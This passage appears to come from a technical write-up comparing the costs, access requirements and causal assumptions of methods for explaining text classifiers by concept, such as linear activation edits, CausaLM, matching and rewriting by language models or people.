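A person can't read an edited activation, so linear edits and CausaLM need separate validation probes. Labelling a second set of 2,000 texts for these probes would cost another $3,500. Matching is cheaper to check because the candidates already have labels. Labelling 100 of the audited texts would cost $175 and show how often the matches preserve the other concepts.

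The table combines these estimates, using CEBaB's rates for human work:

| Method | Passes | Language model | Labels or edits | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit in a middle layer | 8 | none | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| CausaLM | 331 | none | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Matching with one fine-tuned encoder | 36 | none | $3,500 | $175 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 11 | $55 | none | $1,750 |
| Rewriting and rewriting back | 20 | $110 | none | $3,500 |
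| Rewriting by people | 11 | none | $2,500 | $1,750 |

A language model could also supply the labels. At the example prices, labelling 2,000 texts for all ten concepts, with one prompt per text, would cost about $4 instead of $3,500. Gat and colleagues tried this for their matching method and found that its errors were about the same as with human labels. They tested only four familiar aspects of restaurant reviews, so an auditor should still compare some of the model's labels with human ones. If the labels are good enough, the linear edit becomes the cheapest method in the table to set up, though the auditor may still want human labels to check the edit.

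### Access and causal assumptions

An auditor can't use a method without the access it requires, whatever the budget. Abraham and colleagues compared what their seven methods require, but counted only the concept labels needed for the texts being explained. By that count, INLP and CausaLM need none, although both need labels for training. The next table also counts training labels and adds the rewriting methods.

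| Method | Access to the classifier | Concept labels | Confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, such as INLP or LEACE | weights and activations | for training texts | no labels required, but no control either |
| CausaLM | training procedure | for training texts | labels and a causal graph |
| S-Learner | outputs | for training and audited texts | labels |
| Matching on labels | outputs | for candidates and audited texts | labels |
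| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | outputs | for candidates | no labels, but only indirect control |
| Rewriting by a language model | outputs | none, or a few examples | a causal graph for the instructions |
| Rewriting by people | outputs | only for checking | a causal graph for the instructions |

S-Learner and matching on labels can use predicted labels for the audited texts. Abraham and colleagues' BERT model for predicting aspects, trained on the smaller CEBaB training set, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.87 out of 1. Errors in these predictions can lead to poor matches.

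Their table also lists matching as having no control over confounders, which seems too harsh. Matching selects a review with the same labels for the other three aspects, and Gat and colleagues treat this as controlling for those aspects. It does not control for confounders without labels.

To draw the causal graph for ten concepts, an expert must decide for each of 45 pairs whether one concept influences the other. This may take longer than any of the computing, but the auditor can use the same graph for every method. CausaLM also needs labels for any confounder outside the ten concepts. Abraham and colleagues controlled only for the confounder most correlated with each aspect, so even their CausaLM estimates may not have accounted for the others.

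### When the ranking changes

If the classifier is available only through a company's interface, the auditor can use rewriting and matching, but not linear edits or CausaLM. If the company charges for each text, classifying the 10,000 rewrites would add about $10 at the example input price. Matching needs predictions for only 3,000 texts, because the auditor can use the same candidates for every concept.

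Prompting is cheaper when a concept has no labels. Adding an eleventh concept would cost $5.50 for 1,000 rewrites, compared with $350 for human labels on the training texts. The difference grows when the concept is rare. If it appears in 1 percent of texts, people would have to read about 20,000 texts to find 200 examples, which would cost $700 even with one worker per text. But a language model could search the same texts for roughly $30. A model that can rewrite texts for a concept can often label it too, so prompting often saves less than it would if people had to do the labelling.

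An auditor with private data may not be able to use an outside language model. Gat and colleagues mention this limitation, which would apply to many medical records. The auditor could run an open model locally, but would then have to supply the computing power.

Methods that produce texts have an advantage when an audit covers several classifiers. The same 10,000 rewrites can test five classifiers, whereas CausaLM would require training 50 encoders. Linear edits also require new directions for each model, but fitting them takes little time and can reuse the same labels.

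Linear edits and matching suit very large test sets because their labelling costs don't grow with the number of texts audited. Rewriting costs $55 per 1,000 texts, so it matches the $3,500 cost of human labels at about 64,000 texts. If a language model provides the labels for $4, rewriting becomes more expensive at fewer than 100 texts. Rewriting a million texts would cost $55,000 and produce 4 billion tokens, while linear edits would take under four hours on the same processor.

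An auditor who wants only an average effect rarely needs to rewrite a million texts. If individual effects on a predicted probability have a standard deviation of 0.3, rewriting a random sample of 1,000 texts estimates the average to within about 0.02, apart from any bias in the rewrites. The savings from linear edits and matching matter more when every decision needs its own explanation, such as each rejection by a hiring model.
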